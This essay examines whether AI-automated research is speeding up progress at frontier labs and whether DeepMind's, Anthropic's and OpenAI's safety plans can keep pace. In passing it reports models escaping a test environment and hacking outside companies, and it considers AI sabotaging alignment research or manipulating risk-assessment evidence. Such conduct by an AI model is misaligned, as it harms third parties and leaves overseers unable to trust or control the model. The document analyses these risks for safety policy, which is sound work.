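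*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) uses OpenAI's November update to argue against METR's conclusion. AI use by OpenAI's researchers had grown about tenfold since July, and code per contributor had risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled the pace of progress at one company, it should have had a large effect at the other too.

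The challenge is fair, but a count of experiments doesn't show whether researchers chose better ones, and the same is true of the OpenAI figures Naam used. The companies might also count experiments differently. The Anthropic researcher who described trying far more ideas may have meant small tests that OpenAI's count leaves out.

OpenAI's data on individual tasks helps explain the gap between AI use and results. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex programming for inference software, which runs finished models. A company using these agents would save a lot of time on some steps and very little on others, which is the situation Amdahl's law describes.

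### What companies could measure instead

OpenAI divides its own measures into inputs, process and outputs. Inputs include AI use and the time researchers spend on each kind of work, while outputs include code, experiments and scores on a capability index. Inputs are the easiest to count and have grown fastest. A bottleneck would show up as a widening gap between inputs and outputs, so outsiders can't look for one if a company publishes only one kind of measure.

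METR's May review recommended easier improvements: larger staff surveys with more finely graded answers, and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning. Companies could also routinely disclose when each internal model became available to staff and how it scored. METR needed eleven weeks of special access to construct that timeline for Anthropic, and the result changed the apparent trend.

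None of these measures separates AI's contribution from everything else. To isolate it, a company would have to randomly vary AI access or compute between teams, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. METR's 2025 trial randomized AI access for individual programmers, but METR later ran into difficulties because people who depend on AI avoid working without it.

### How forecasters have done

METR's finding surprised many people who follow AI closely. According to Mowshowitz, they included METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt's forecast was also too low if METR's central estimate is right. Mowshowitz was not surprised. He had already made major changes to his expectations and made only minor ones after the finding.

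Even forecasts of very fast progress may have been too slow. Mowshowitz puts the doubling several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. An earlier thread quoted by wunan made a similar comparison using the survey of Claude Opus 4.5 users. Taken at face value, their answers put progress ahead of even the most aggressive scenarios, but the thread's author suspected the answers were inflated.

These misses are a good reason to distrust confident predictions that progress will stay slow, but they are weaker evidence about bottlenecks in research. If Anthropic's pace rose mainly because of hiring or a late gain from reasoning models, forecasters could have been wrong about the pace and still right about how much AI would speed up research.

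Combined revenue is a poor guide to acceleration, because its growth can speed up even when no company is growing faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it grew.

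Todd has since extrapolated Anthropic's figures on research automation. He concluded, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, and that research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The extrapolation uses only a few months of ratings by Claude models, and assumes that the tasks left to people will be no harder to automate than those AI has already taken over.

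## Whether developers' safety plans depend on the bottlenecks

A developer's safety plan depends on a continuity premise, the assumption that capabilities will not jump far between rounds of checks. A developer that runs checks after a set increase in effective compute can check more often when progress speeds up. If it instead checks every few months, more progress happens between checks as the pace rises, so the premise holds only if something limits the pace.

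### Google DeepMind's premise

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that "there will not be large discontinuous jumps in general AI capabilities" as long as compute, research effort and data grow fairly gradually. They "do not rely on any restriction on the rate of progress" in calendar time, because they think automated research could plausibly set off a runaway feedback loop.

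The monthly gain in capabilities is the gain per unit of input multiplied by the input added that month. DeepMind's premise limits only the gain per unit of input, while automated research adds input faster. If a company tested its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, each test would cover the same increase whether it took six months or three weeks.

With this premise, DeepMind can test its safety methods on each generation of models and prepare only for the capabilities it foresees over the next few increases in scale. It can also tolerate sudden gains if they are rare, affect only narrow skills, and don't take a model from failing at a task to doing it reliably in a single step.

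Shah and colleagues cite bottlenecks as a reason to expect smooth progress, not slow progress. When thousands of researchers work on a technology, they divide it into many smaller problems. If all of these need solving, a breakthrough on one achieves little until there is enough progress on the others. If one solution can substitute for another, total progress is the sum of many partly independent advances, so jumps in individual advances even out.

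They also point to past results in which researchers predicted average scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times as much compute. On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to scoring above 90% in one step. The two they describe each involved roughly ten times as much training compute or more.

An error of 20 points is large, however, and these results come from a time when people did nearly all the research. Jumps are also less likely to even out if one new model speeds up work on every problem at once. Shah and colleagues would count that as a jump in research effort, so capabilities would still follow the inputs. But their premise also requires the inputs to grow gradually, and in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, research labour rises 900-fold on the first day of full automation.

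Shah and colleagues accept that automated research could cause a large jump in capabilities over a short calendar time. They expect AI to do much of the safety work too, so that the thinking that goes into preparing for new capabilities grows along with them. DeepMind's premise can therefore hold even if the feedback loop is fast, but its plan then depends on safety work speeding up as well.

### Anthropic's review timetable

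The timetable in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, implies an assumption that AI progress will be continuous over a period of months, though the policy doesn't state this assumption or use bottlenecks to argue that progress will be slow. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. It asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report.

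A model that staff start using just after one report's cut-off date might therefore not appear in the next report for seven months. However, if Anthropic decides that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, though the policy sets no deadline for making that decision.

Anthropic used to link its checks more closely to capabilities. The October 2024 version of the policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements. The current policy's example of normal progress is a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain in total. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months. At twice the pace it takes 3.8 months, so the old rule would have automatically shortened the interval between assessments.

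The 2024 version also lengthened the limit for post-training improvements from three months to six, because Anthropic had found that checking every three months left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and develop better methods.

### A six-month review at a faster pace

The table shows how much progress, measured at the old pace, would happen during a 30-day outside review and a six-month cycle. The last column uses Anthropic's example of ninefold growth a year.

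| Pace of progress | During a 30-day review | During a six-month cycle | Growth in effective compute over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 month | 6 months | 3-fold |
| 2 times | 2 months | 1 year | 9-fold |
| 5 times | 5 months | 2.5 years | 243-fold |
| 10 times | 10 months | 5 years | About 59,000-fold |

At about twice the old pace of progress, which is METR's estimate, Anthropic could keep the amount of progress between reviews the same by publishing one every three months, as its policy already allows. At ten times the old pace, it would need a full review every 18 days, which is less time than it gives outside reviewers to comment. The timetable is therefore workable for the moderate speedup that Lambert and other sceptics expect, but not for the speedups in Davidson and Houlden's faster simulations.

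Reviews have already fallen behind model releases. METR published its review of Anthropic's February report on 8 May, after Anthropic had released Mythos Preview, which was more capable than any model the report covered.

In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned in a primer that AI research could speed up enough to outpace testing. Outside testers can hire more staff or automate their tests, but they can't decide when a company starts training its next model.

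### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for automated AI research, which its models can cross in two ways. They could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which Anthropic defines as follows:

- It observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly.
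- Automated research is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, such that progress seems likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. If compute still tripled, methods would have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold. Anthropic distinguishes this from a labour speedup, noting that "doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress".

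Bottlenecks matter to the threshold because of its condition about further acceleration. If Anthropic believed that progress would level off at twice the old pace, it could argue that it had not crossed the threshold even after a doubling.

In July, Anthropic also excluded from its threshold cases where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall rate stays constant or falls. Suppose slower growth in chip supply would have halved the pace, but automated research restores it. The threshold doesn't apply, even though AI has doubled what the pace would have been. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may continue. But if chip supply recovered, progress could speed up suddenly at a company that already relied heavily on automated researchers.

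In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra quotes the filing and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She relies on METR's central estimate of a doubling and its judgement that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. Her case is stronger because Anthropic's policy requires only that AI's role be plausible.

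The case can still be disputed, since METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of only 1.3x. The condition about further acceleration is also hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic can continue past the threshold, but crossing it commits the company to ambitious security projects, detailed logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and stronger attempts to break its own safeguards. It must also obtain an outside review of any Risk Report on such models if redactions prevent readers from assessing the report's conclusions. Some of this work could take many months, so Anthropic would have to start well before crossing the threshold.

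Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including security against the most capable governments and a strong argument that models have not acquired dangerous goals, but it says it cannot commit to these measures on its own.

Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can make a strong safety case and it has not yet matched their precautions. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an earlier policy required the company to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that AI would be safe.

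### OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also measures acceleration in calendar time. A model reaches its "High" threshold for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. OpenAI must then have strong security controls in place.

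The "Critical" threshold is fully automated AI research. OpenAI can identify it by either of two signs. The earlier sign is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The later sign is that AI produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the example of getting from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. At this threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

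OpenAI says this level would be dangerous because new capabilities and risks could appear so quickly that "our current oversight practices are insufficient". Its oversight therefore assumes that capabilities will advance gradually in calendar time. OpenAI sets the threshold without arguing that bottlenecks will keep the pace of progress below it.

If the faster pace lasted six months, OpenAI could build about six generations of models, or two and a half years of progress at the old rate, before the later sign was complete. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates about three years of progress. It also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generation precisely and that no outside evaluator checks this threshold.

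A fivefold speedup is also far beyond what strong bottlenecks would allow. If chips contributed half of past growth and their supply grew no faster, methods would have to improve nine times as fast to reach it. With a σ of 1, that requires an 81-fold labour speedup. With a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour would be enough. The later sign would therefore appear only if compute bottlenecks were fairly weak, in which case progress could accelerate a great deal before the rule took effect. The early sign could avoid this delay, but only if OpenAI recognised it promptly.

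Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

### Checks triggered by capabilities

Developers have a good reply to the problem of calendar time. They can act when a model reaches a certain capability, use automated researchers to speed up safety work, and slow development if safety work still falls behind.

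OpenAI has already used a capability trigger. Its *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that the Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first to do so, and needed stronger safeguards. But in July, before OpenAI reached this conclusion, its models had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies.

Capability triggers also need tests that are hard enough. The critic of OpenAI's threshold proposes halting when AI succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two months. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours and was already near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Two months of full-time work is about 20 times as long. Someone has to write such tasks and find out how long people take to do them, but a company can build a more capable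 model without waiting for the results.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed log-perplexity as a measure that doesn't need new tasks. It describes how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026) reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. At around 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve mathematics problems that its researchers had thought about for years.

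Pachocki expects more new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7. He does not know what they will be, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as writing that "we may not be testing for them today". He suggests that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

This also tests DeepMind's premise. A company can learn from a smooth measure that its next model will be better without learning what the model will be able to do. Log-perplexity also doesn't reflect many of the gains from post-training.

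Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Companies could correct for this by measuring prediction error per character on the same text, but they would still have to agree on which text to use.

### Whether safety work can keep up

OpenAI plans to use AI for safety research as well as for capabilities. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) sets out a plan to build an automated researcher, work with it on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and keep people involved as AI improves itself. Keeping people involved would deliberately preserve a bottleneck.

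Suppose a round of safety work takes six months, of which four go on tests, analysis and fixes that AI can do. The other two go on outside review and decisions by people. If AI does its share ten times as fast, the round takes 2.4 months:

4/10 + 2 = 2.4 months

| Pace of capability progress | Progress at the old pace during one round |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.8 months |
| 5 times | 12 months |
| 10 times | 24 months |

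In this example, automation more than makes up for capabilities advancing twice as fast, but not five times as fast. If they advanced more than three times as fast as before, each round would cover more than the original six months of progress, even if AI did its share instantly.

The human share of the work may be harder to reduce in safety than in capabilities research, because it is hard to measure whether a model would behave well in untested situations. AI can speed up some safety work, as it did in Anthropic's April experiment, but the agents in that experiment had a clear score to improve.

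Shah and colleagues propose that each generation of AI help align the next, but they warn that this works only if the earlier models are themselves aligned. A misaligned model could sabotage the research, and people might struggle to detect the sabotage because new research is hard to check. Anthropic likewise says that once AI does much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, reviewers must consider that the AI may have manipulated the evidence. Automating more of the work could therefore require people to do more checking.

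Timing may also hold back safety work more than capabilities research. If Davidson is right, automated researchers can learn how to improve AI from ever smaller experiments. But no matter how much a developer learns from smaller models, it can't finish testing a new model until that model exists. DeepMind also relies on releasing models gradually, partly because users find capabilities that the company missed. AI can't easily speed up this process, and DeepMind may already be using the model to build the next one.

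A shortage of chips would affect both safety and capabilities work. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%, which leaves less compute for other work. If the company keeps that compute for monitoring, a shortage slows capabilities work without weakening the monitoring.

### The option to slow down

A pause is the only one of these answers that doesn't require safety work to keep up with capabilities, because it stops the development of new models. OpenAI has shown that a company can act quickly. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company suspended some training after the July hacking incident, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI also slowed Astra's release, while Anthropic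 said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its August report.

Stopping for longer is harder if competitors continue. The Decoder reports that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic says one company could pause immediately, but this would mostly change who was in the lead. A joint pause needs ways to check that nobody is training in secret, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic notes that governments took decades to work out how to verify nuclear treaties, and says there isn't that much time for AI.

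OpenAI's leaders have also asked for limits. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) called in September for stronger safeguards and international coordination. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Agreements on such measures depend on negotiation between companies and governments, which automated researchers can do little to speed up.

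Compute bottlenecks would make any slowdown easier to carry out. If progress depends on large training runs and near-frontier experiments, companies and inspectors can slow it by restricting the use of large clusters. OpenAI's August measures allowed smaller training runs and other research to continue. If automated researchers could make rapid progress through small experiments on existing chips, restrictions like these would slow them much less, and inspectors would have to monitor the research itself.
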